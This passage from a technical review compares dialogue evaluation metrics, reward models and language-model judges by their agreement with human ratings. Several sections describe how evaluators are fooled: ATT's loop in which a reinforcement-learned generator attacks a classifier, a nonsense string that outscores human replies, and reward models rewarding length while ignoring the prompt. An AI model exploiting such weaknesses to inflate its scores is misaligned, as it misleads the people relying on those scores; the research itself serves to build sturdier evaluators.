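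Unlike DialogRPT's loss, this one also limits the overall level of the scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and good replies must average at least 0.6 more than random ones, then in every context good replies must average at least 0.6 and random ones at most 0.4. This should make scores from different conversations easier to compare.

A second stage uses human ratings to set the scale. Ye and colleagues trained on 90% of 300 rated replies. The loss is the squared difference between the score and the rating, plus a penalty (with a weight of 5) for moving the network's internal values away from those learned in the first stage. Without the penalty, the network nearly memorized the ratings. Its scores had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.945 on the training replies but only 0.369 on ConvAI2, a corpus based on PersonaChat. With the penalty, the correlations were 0.832 and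 0.554.

The next table compares QuantiDCE with two other metrics and with a version of QuantiDCE trained on two levels in the first stage. All four were trained on DailyDialog++, and the figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings on two other corpora.

| Metric | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 0.266 | −0.040 |
| GRADE | 0.503 | 0.344 |
| QuantiDCE with two levels | 0.504 | 0.389 |
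| QuantiDCE | 0.554 | 0.393 |

The third coherence level raised the correlation by 0.05 on ConvAI2 and by almost nothing on Empathetic Dialogues. The human ratings mattered even less, since QuantiDCE already reached 0.540 on ConvAI2 without them. When the second training stage used fewer than about 70% of the ratings, it made the metric worse. Removing the ordering loss changed the correlation to −0.522, because the network had learned to separate the levels but put them in the wrong order.

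QuantiDCE is harder than GRADE to fool with near-copies. When someone booking a flight is asked "Round-trip or one-way?" and replies "Round trip or one way trip?", the human rating is 2.10. Ye and colleagues report scores of 2.85 from QuantiDCE and 4.52 from GRADE.

Researchers still use QuantiDCE as a ready-made metric, but it may no longer detect important differences. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, had four language models write conversations between people with cheerful or gloomy personas. Across 20 combinations of model and persona type, QuantiDCE's averages ranged only from 3.01 to 3.17, while GPT-4o's coherence ratings ranged from 3.77 to 4.65. GPT-4o gave LLaMA-3.1 an average of 4.52 and Gemma-2 an average of 3.88, but QuantiDCE gave both about 3.1. We can't tell from the scores alone which metric is right, but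 one trained to spot replies about the wrong topic could easily miss the subtler faults of newer models.

### Distance from human replies

Even a classifier trained on many kinds of bad reply may give a confident answer about a reply unlike any of them. *DENSITY* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by changing how the network produces a score.

Suppose a network computes one feature, which is around 5 for real replies and around −5 for random ones. A classifier would put its boundary near 0. If a strange reply has a value of 50, the classifier will be even more confident that the reply is good, because 50 is further from the boundary. But if the values for real replies have a standard deviation of 1, this reply is 45 standard deviations from their mean, so a score based on distance from that mean would be very low.

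DEnsity does this with all the numbers in BERT's output. The researchers first train a ranker on random negatives, then run every real pair of context and reply through it and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the outputs. A new pair with output h gets the score

−√[(h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)ᵀ]

This is the Mahalanobis distance with a minus sign. It counts a deviation as large if it is unusual for that feature among real replies.

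An ordinary ranker compares replies only within a context, so it can give similar outputs for a good reply in one conversation and a bad reply in another. A second training loss addresses this by pulling the outputs for real pairs from all conversations together and pushing the outputs for negatives away from them.

In one example, someone asks a chatbot, "Do you want beef or lamb?" and it answers, "Sticks, please." People rated the reply 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. USR's retrieval score was 0.96, and DEnsity's score was 0.39.

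DEnsity correlated best with human ratings on all four sets in the study, but most of its gain came from the second loss. On one set of DailyDialog ratings, the Spearman correlation was 0.537 for an ordinary classifier, 0.551 for one with the second loss, and 0.570 for DEnsity. On another set, the correlations were 0.221, 0.291 and 0.295. Without the second loss, using distance lowered the correlation on the first set and raised it on the second.

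The distance is more useful for replies with unfamiliar faults. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues used a dataset in which Khalid and Lee had damaged good replies by repeating words, putting the previous speaker's turn in front, or contradicting the context. Distance detected this damage better than the classifier did, although the network had trained only on random negatives. Distance and the classifier were about equally good at rejecting random replies. But DEnsity gives nearly all well-rated replies very high scores, so it is less suitable for picking the best of several good drafts.

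### Do the gains carry over to new attacks?

Training a ranker on one kind of bad reply can help it recognize another. Gupta and colleagues tested BERT on DailyDialog++'s human-written adversarial replies. Its accuracy was 77.8% after training on random negatives, 87.5% after training on both random and mask-and-fill negatives, and 91.2% after training on human-written negatives. The machine-made mask-and-fill negatives therefore gave most of the improvement that human-written ones did. Training on rule-altered replies did not improve accuracy (77.2%), even though it had improved agreement with raters.

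Training on adversarial negatives can also make a ranker less accurate on random ones. Sai and colleagues trained some models on adversarial negatives alone. The accuracy of RUBER-Large, a bigger version of RUBER, rose from 68.9% to 90.5% on adversarial replies but fell from 82.4% to 64.0% on random ones. The model may have learned to treat words shared with the context as a sign of a bad reply. Training on both adversarial and random negatives avoided most of the drop.

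These tests all use a fixed list of bad replies, while a chatbot trained to maximize a score keeps looking for new ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, built such a search into the training of ATT. They started from DialogRPT's human_vs_machine classifier and repeated two phases:

1. In the attack phase, a generator based on DialoGPT writes several replies to each context. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely if the classifier scores it above the average for that context. The phase ends when the classifier's accuracy falls below a threshold or the generator reaches a limit on training steps.
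2. In the defense phase, the generator's replies become new negatives, and the classifier trains with the same pairwise loss as DialogRPT until its accuracy recovers.

The generator returns to its original state before each attack, because one that has learned to write gibberish is hard to steer back to good English. The classifier trains on the replies from all earlier attacks so that it doesn't forget them.

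At first, the generator tended to find one pattern that fooled the classifier in most contexts. The researchers therefore multiplied the classifier's score by the relevance ranker's and took the square root, so a reply also had to fit its context to score well. For example, a reply with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.3. After about 30 rounds, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 0.75 against its own generator.

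The next table shows how often each model told human replies from machine-written ones. "Greedy" means the chatbot always chose the most probable next word, and "sampled" means it drew words at random according to their probabilities.

| Source of the machine replies | Ordinary classifier | ATT |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, greedy | 0.807 | 0.877 |
| DialoGPT, sampled | 0.458 | 0.695 |
| GPT-3, greedy | 0.699 | 0.857 |
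| GPT-3, sampled | 0.460 | 0.626 |
| Copy of a turn from the context | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| ATT's own generator, worst case | 0.518 | 0.853 |

Training on fixed negatives can give a classifier only narrow protection. The ordinary classifier, human_vs_machine, had an accuracy of about 0.98 against DialoGPT in DialogRPT's own test but below 0.5 here, apparently because DialoGPT's words were selected by a different method.

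ATT did better, and some of the gain carried over to GPT-3, which it was not trained on. But it still misjudged more than a third of GPT-3's sampled replies.

ATT also failed against the new search by Deriu and colleagues, which found a nonsense string of numbers and swear words that scored higher than human replies on PersonaChat. The search used a different chatbot and conversations unlike the Reddit threads ATT had trained on. Gao and colleagues had stopped training ATT when their own generator could no longer fool it, which didn't guarantee that it would resist a different generator or work on a new kind of conversation.

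## Do larger reward models and language-model judges do better?

Newer evaluators mostly agree with people better than DialogRPT does, but larger models don't always do better. Some newer evaluators are reward models, which learn from pairs of replies and output a number, as DialogRPT does. Others are language-model judges, general models such as GPT-4o that follow written instructions to rate a reply or choose between two.

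### The same loss in a larger network

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the modern models most similar to DialogRPT's feedback rankers, starting from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The models score replies in the same way as DialogRPT and train on pairs with the same loss. The labels also come from votes. Each pair has two answers to the same post, and the one with the higher net vote is labeled as better.

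The largest network is about 200 times the size of DialogRPT but was trained on fewer pairs, 15 million compared with roughly 23 million for each DialogRPT model. Its pairs come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of Reddit.

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange after training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. The table shows accuracy on three tests, where guessing would give about 50%:

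| Source of training pairs | People's choices between chatbot answers | Correct against incorrect answers | RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

The model trained on Reddit predicted which chatbot answer people preferred only five points better than guessing, though it was 20 times the size of DialogRPT. Reddit votes therefore seem a poor guide to what people want from an AI assistant. They may be a better guide to casual conversation, because requests to an assistant look more like Stack Exchange questions than chat.

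A model trained on votes on mathematics answers learned as much about general preferences as one trained on votes from the whole site. This is surprising because the Stanford team behind SHP had found that preferences transfer poorly between unrelated subreddits. Perhaps mathematicians on Stack Exchange reward qualities that matter everywhere, such as correctness and completeness, while subreddits differ more in taste.

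### What improves with scale

Wang and colleagues then tracked the loss on 12 test sets as they trained the three sizes on more and more of the 15 million pairs. The results fell into three groups:

- On adversarial tests, the worse answer is well written but contains a factual error, leaves something out or goes off topic. The loss fell steadily with more data for all three sizes.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and programming, one answer is demonstrably right. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them.
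- On subjective tests, people or GPT-4 chose the answer they preferred. More data did not steadily help any of the models, and the largest did about as well as the middle one.

The adversarial result is the most encouraging one for judging coherence, because these tests include fluent answers to the wrong question. DialogRPT's feedback rankers, which also learned from votes, could barely distinguish real replies from random ones. The results probably differ because Stack Exchange users vote down answers that miss the question, which trains the model to score such answers lower. But the tests use answers to requests, so the improvement may not extend to short conversational replies.

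Length explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the model was right on about 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. As training continued, the first figure stayed roughly constant and the second rose, so the model relied less and less on length. That lowers its score on a test whose judges prefer long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model was better than the middle one at predicting people's choices, but more training data still didn't help, which they call an open question.

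Training on forum votes also helps a model that is then fine-tuned on a smaller set of more careful judgments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, with and without the forum training first. The forum training raised accuracy on one adversarial test from 78.9% to 86.6%, but raised accuracy in predicting people's choices only from 63.3% to 64.9%. With 800,000 comparisons, the gains shrank to 2.3 and 0.6 points. Even the best version of the largest model predicted people's choices only 68.9% of the time, partly because people disagree with each other.

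### How well do language-model judges agree with people?

In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's for casual conversations but poorly for conversations with a practical purpose. They asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and then rate whole conversations from 1 to 5. Their instructions explained how strict to be, because its ratings had been too high in early trials.

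| Conversations | Number | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| FED, casual chat in English | 125 | 0.683 |
| MultiWOZ, tasks such as booking a hotel | 100 | 0.268 |
| SGD, other practical tasks in English | 100 | 0.253 |
| JDDC, practical tasks in Chinese | 100 | 0.222 |

The FED figure is far above DialogRPT's −0.214 on whole FED conversations. It could be slightly inflated, because the FED ratings have been public since 2020 and GPT-4o may have seen them in training. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) point out in *OPENLGAUGE* that researchers can't control for this kind of leak when a company keeps its training data private.

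The other three figures are imprecise. With 100 conversations, a correlation of 0.222 is compatible with a true value between about 0.03 and 0.40. People also rated user satisfaction in these sets, but overall quality in FED. Still, all three figures are so much lower than 0.683 that a good result on chat doesn't guarantee a good result elsewhere.

#### Two competitions

*Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the eleventh Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC), in which teams competed to match hidden human ratings. Teams scored single replies in English, Chinese and Spanish for relevance, appropriateness, richness of content and grammar. The winning entry's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.488 with the human ratings, compared with 0.184 for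 the organizers' baseline.

The winner combined ChatGPT's ratings with scores from XLM-R, a multilingual model similar to BERT and much smaller than ChatGPT. Some of the XLM-R scores came from classifiers trained to recognize a valid next sentence, which is close to what DialogRPT's relevance ranker does. The team learned the weight of each part from rated examples.

A second task used reworded versions of the English replies to test whether the metrics still worked. The same team won with 0.489. Another team combined several metrics with ratings from LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter language model, and scored 0.270, below the baseline's 0.339.

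The results for whole conversations are less reliable. The winner's average of 0.685 gives each language equal weight, though there were only three Spanish conversations. Its average over English and Chinese is 0.624. On reworded English conversations it scored 0.303, below the baseline's 0.480. The baseline simply adds a reply's similarity to the previous sentence and the probability that a language model assigns to the reply.

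*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelfth edition, which used stronger chatbots. Students held conversations of about 15 turns with six assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and rated each one on ten qualities. The organizers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters as judges, because they wanted efficient methods that didn't depend on prompting the most powerful models. The results therefore don't show how well the best judges of the time would have done.

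No team beat the organizers' baseline, a prompted Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On the 120 test conversations, its Spearman correlation was 0.377 for overall quality and 0.234 for relevance. The two teams' correlations for relevance were 0.081 and 0.074. The baseline's official average over all ten qualities was 0.168, but the organizers ignored minus signs in case a team had scored some quality in reverse. The baseline's correlations for trust, skill and proactivity were negative, and keeping the minus signs lowers its average to 0.122.

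All the automatic metrics also favored the conversations with Mistral's assistant, which the students ranked much lower. Mendonça and colleagues call this strange and suggest it explains why the metrics did worse on the test set than in development.

Larger judges also have trouble with strong chatbots. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to detect the real faults in conversations written by a language model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and current models may well do better, but the good result on FED doesn't establish that because FED's chatbots date from 2020.

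### Can a small trained metric beat a large judge?

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do essentially the same job. Both score a text, and the score should match human judgment. But researchers develop them in separate fields, under different names, and so repeat each other's mistakes. In Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of the works that papers cited came from the other field. DialogRPT fits both categories, since it has a reward model's loss and other researchers use it as a metric.

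To show what the separation costs, Gehrmann took a test in which reward models pick the better of two translations, and ran CometKiwi on it. CometKiwi is a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters. The table gives its accuracy on the difficult pairs, next to the two best language models:

| Direction of translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
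| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |

Gehrmann stresses the first two rows, where the small, specialized metric is about as good as the best of the much larger language models, or better. On translations into English, though, it is 12 and 18 points behind GPT-4o.

In the second experiment, Gehrmann gave several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instructions as the human annotators for judging whether a summary's content came from the original article. The models' ratings had Pearson correlations of between 0.42 and 0.50 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.59 for a metric fine-tuned on ratings from the same dataset. Fine-tuning gave the metric an advantage because it could learn the annotators' habits, and Gehrmann concedes that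 quirks in the annotations may explain part of the gap.

The two reasoning models in this experiment gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed with each other on only 73%. Strong judges may therefore share mistakes, so agreement from a second judge is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

Neither experiment used dialogue, but evidence from dialogue supports the same conclusion. In *Soda-Eval*, fine-tuning open models on GPT-4's labels worked better than giving them a few examples in their prompt.

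### Comparing a reply with other conversations

Park, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *PairEval*, combined a judge with a ranker. Their metric is a language model that reads instructions and chooses between replies, after fine-tuning on pairs of good and bad replies. To score a reply, it works as follows:

1. Pick three human conversations at random from DailyDialog. The same three serve as the comparison for every reply in the test.
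2. Put the reply and its context into a prompt next to one of these conversations, and ask which final reply is better, A or B.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to the letter of the reply under test. Then swap the two conversations and ask again.
4. Do this for all three conversations and average the six probabilities.

For example, if the six probabilities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.70. Unlike DialogRPT, PairEval compares all replies with the same three conversations, so its scores for different contexts are on a common scale.

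The underlying model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80,000 examples from DailyDialog, using both random replies and the adversarial replies that Sai and colleagues had collected. A second version, for two test sets based on PersonaChat, learned from 65,000 examples with random negatives. As a control, they trained the same model on the same data to answer yes or no when asked whether a single reply is good. They call this DirectEval. These are Spearman correlations with human ratings of single replies:

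| Ratings | PairEval | DirectEval | Claude 1.3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-DailyDialog | 0.558 | 0.451 | 0.349 |
| DailyDialog, 900 replies | 0.707 | 0.700 | – |
| GRADE-ConvAI2 | 0.566 | 0.562 | 0.618 |
| USR-PersonaChat | 0.711 | 0.750 | 0.515 |
| USR-TopicalChat | 0.722 | 0.739 | 0.499 |
| FED | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.499 |

Yeh and colleagues had tested DialogRPT on five of these six sets and found no correlation above 0.16. PairEval did much better, and it also beat Claude 1.3, an early commercial model, on four of the five sets where both were tested.

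The comparisons themselves seem to have contributed little to this. PairEval's average is 0.631 and DirectEval's is 0.618, and without GRADE-DailyDialog, DirectEval would be slightly ahead. The comparisons improved Pearson correlation more (0.585 against 0.498), so PairEval's scores are better spaced even where their order is no better.

The training mattered much more. Without fine-tuning, and with one comparison conversation instead of three, the same model's average correlation on Topical-Chat was 0.43. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.72. Replacing the adversarial negatives with random ones lowered the correlation on GRADE-DailyDialog from 0.564 to 0.396, but by less than 0.07 on the other three datasets in that test.

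PairEval also handles ordinary dull replies well. Park and colleagues gave it pairs of original replies and the damaged versions made by Khalid and Lee. It ranked the original above a dull reply 97.1% of the time and above a repetitive one 98.4% of the time. DirectEval, which scored each reply separately, did so 97.5% and 71.9% of the time. Comparing two replies directly evidently makes repetition easier to detect. However, these tests don't cover a deliberate search for high scores, and fixed replies have also received high scores from language-model judges.

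PairEval may be more sensitive than older metrics to differences between modern chatbots. Jun and Lee used both QuantiDCE and PairEval to score four language models. QuantiDCE gave all four nearly the same scores, but PairEval ranked LLaMA-3.1 first, followed by Qwen-2.5, Ministral and Gemma-2, for every one of the five types of persona pairing. GPT-4o's coherence ratings gave the same order for all five. This agreement makes it less likely that the differences are noise, but people might still rank the models differently.

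### Do the newer evaluators read the context?

A reward model can lower its loss without making much use of the context, which reward-model researchers call the prompt. Most pairs of answers appear in the training data with only one prompt. If the model learns that detailed, polite answers usually win, it will get many pairs right whatever the question was.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, depend on the prompt. They kept the two answers in each pair but replaced the prompt with others from the dataset. The difference between the two scores stayed centered on its original value, even though the better answer to one prompt is often no better for another.

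DialogRPT's feedback rankers have the same weakness, but its relevance ranker can't rely so easily on the reply's text alone. The same comment can be the real reply in one context and the randomly chosen alternative in another, so its text is little help in identifying the real reply.

#### Splitting the score

Mao and colleagues divide the score difference for a pair of answers into a prompt-free part, which is the same after every prompt, and a prompt-related part. Let Δ(x) be the difference after prompt x, and F the prompt-free part. They choose F so that

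average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − F) = ½

where σ is the sigmoid. After subtracting F, the model has no preference between the two answers on average, so any preference that remains must depend on the prompt. The left side falls as F rises, which makes F easy to find by repeatedly halving an interval.

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the first answer leads by 3 after one prompt and by 2 after the other. F is then 2.5. Subtracting it from the two leads gives 0.5 and −0.5, whose sigmoids, 0.62 and 0.38, average to ½. Only 0.5 of the lead of 3 after the first prompt depends on the prompt.

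The average gives more weight to prompts that are likely to have produced these two answers. If the answers are so specific that only one prompt could have produced them, F equals the whole difference, even if the model made close use of the prompt. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their split may not give the true values, and they use it to guide training rather than as a score in its own right.

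In each round of training, they update the model on pairs with a small prompt-free difference and put the others back for later. This stops the model from strengthening a preference that it already holds regardless of the prompt. They trained on 300,000 pairs and compared the method with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial combinations of prompts and answers. These are average accuracies on RewardBench:

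| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Two smaller experiments used Reddit pairs from SHP and a 1-billion-parameter model. In the first, the longer answer won in 80% of the pairs. The model scored 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training, about the same as guessing, and 55.8% with the new method.

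In the second experiment, the researchers copied half of the pairs and swapped the winner and loser in each copy. They also changed the prompt in each copy to ask for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever made the swapped label correct. A model can learn from both versions only if it uses the prompt, because otherwise the labels contradict each other. The score fell with ordinary training from 52.0% without the copies to 46.4% with them, while the new method reached 51.6%.

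RewardBench measures attention to the prompt only indirectly, so the gains of 0.09 and 0.10 in the main experiment could also have other causes. The second small experiment is better evidence because the model had to use the prompt to resolve the contradiction.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a small "prompt decoder" to make a reward model depend more on the prompt. The decoder trains in less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides a reward model's internal numbers into two groups, one meant to hold irrelevant features such as length and flattery, and computes the score from only the other group. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on mathematics and dialogue.

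Gehrmann cites two studies in which the level of detail in a language-model judge's prompt made little difference to its performance. This implies that such judges rely heavily on built-in standards of quality, so a researcher who asks one to rate only coherence may get something closer to a rating of overall quality.

### Cost, repeatability and bias

The newer evaluators need far more computation for each reply:

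| Evaluator | Parameters | Work for one reply |
|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT's relevance ranker | 0.355 billion | One score |
| PairEval | 7 billion | Six comparisons |
| WorldPM, largest version | 72 billion | One score |
| OPENLGAUGE, full version | 27 to 123 billion in each of six models | Five written reviews, then a merged one |

PairEval's network is about 20 times the size of DialogRPT and runs six times per reply, so it needs more than 100 times as much computation, even before counting the second conversation in each prompt. The difference hardly matters for grading a few hundred replies, but it matters a lot for a chatbot that ranks ten drafts before every answer.

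Scores from commercial judges are also hard to reproduce because, as Kartáč and colleagues point out, a company can change a model without notice or withdraw it. Mayr and colleagues reduced this risk by using a dated version of GPT-4o and its least random setting, but the dated version will not be available forever. Keeping a copy of an open model avoids the problem, and open models aren't always worse. On the factual accuracy of summaries, the full version of OPENLGAUGE had an average Spearman correlation of 0.689 with human judgments, compared with 0.637 for GPT-4. Its makers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reviews written by the full version, to make evaluation cheaper.

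PairEval adds a small source of variation, because its scores depend on which conversations it draws for comparison. Over 15 draws of a single comparison conversation, the standard deviation of its correlation with raters was about 0.01 or less. Without fine-tuning, the standard deviation was between 0.03 and 0.05.

Fine-tuning also reduced the effect of the order in which the replies were presented. The untrained model's Pearson correlation with the FED ratings was 0.414 when the reply under test came first and 0.233 when it came second. After fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.453 and 0.454.

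Bias towards length is harder to remove because length and quality are correlated. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* explains that people usually prefer more detailed answers, which are also longer. A model can then learn to reward length instead of detail. DialogRPT's scores also rise with length on some corpora, so length bias in newer models is not a reason to prefer DialogRPT.

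Language models also tend to favor text that resembles their own, but this can't fully explain the DSTC-12 result. Metrics built on Llama, Qwen and smaller encoders all favored Mistral's assistant, even though Llama and Qwen come from other companies.

A small ranker is still useful when a job needs a score in a fraction of a second or scores for millions of replies. It can also add information to a large judge's rating, as the winning entry in DSTC-11 shows. *SLIDE* (2024) combines a large language model with a small model trained to separate good replies from bad ones, and reports better agreement with people. For either role, PairEval's results suggest that a newer language model, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples including some adversarial replies, would be a much better starting point than DialogRPT's released relevance ranker.
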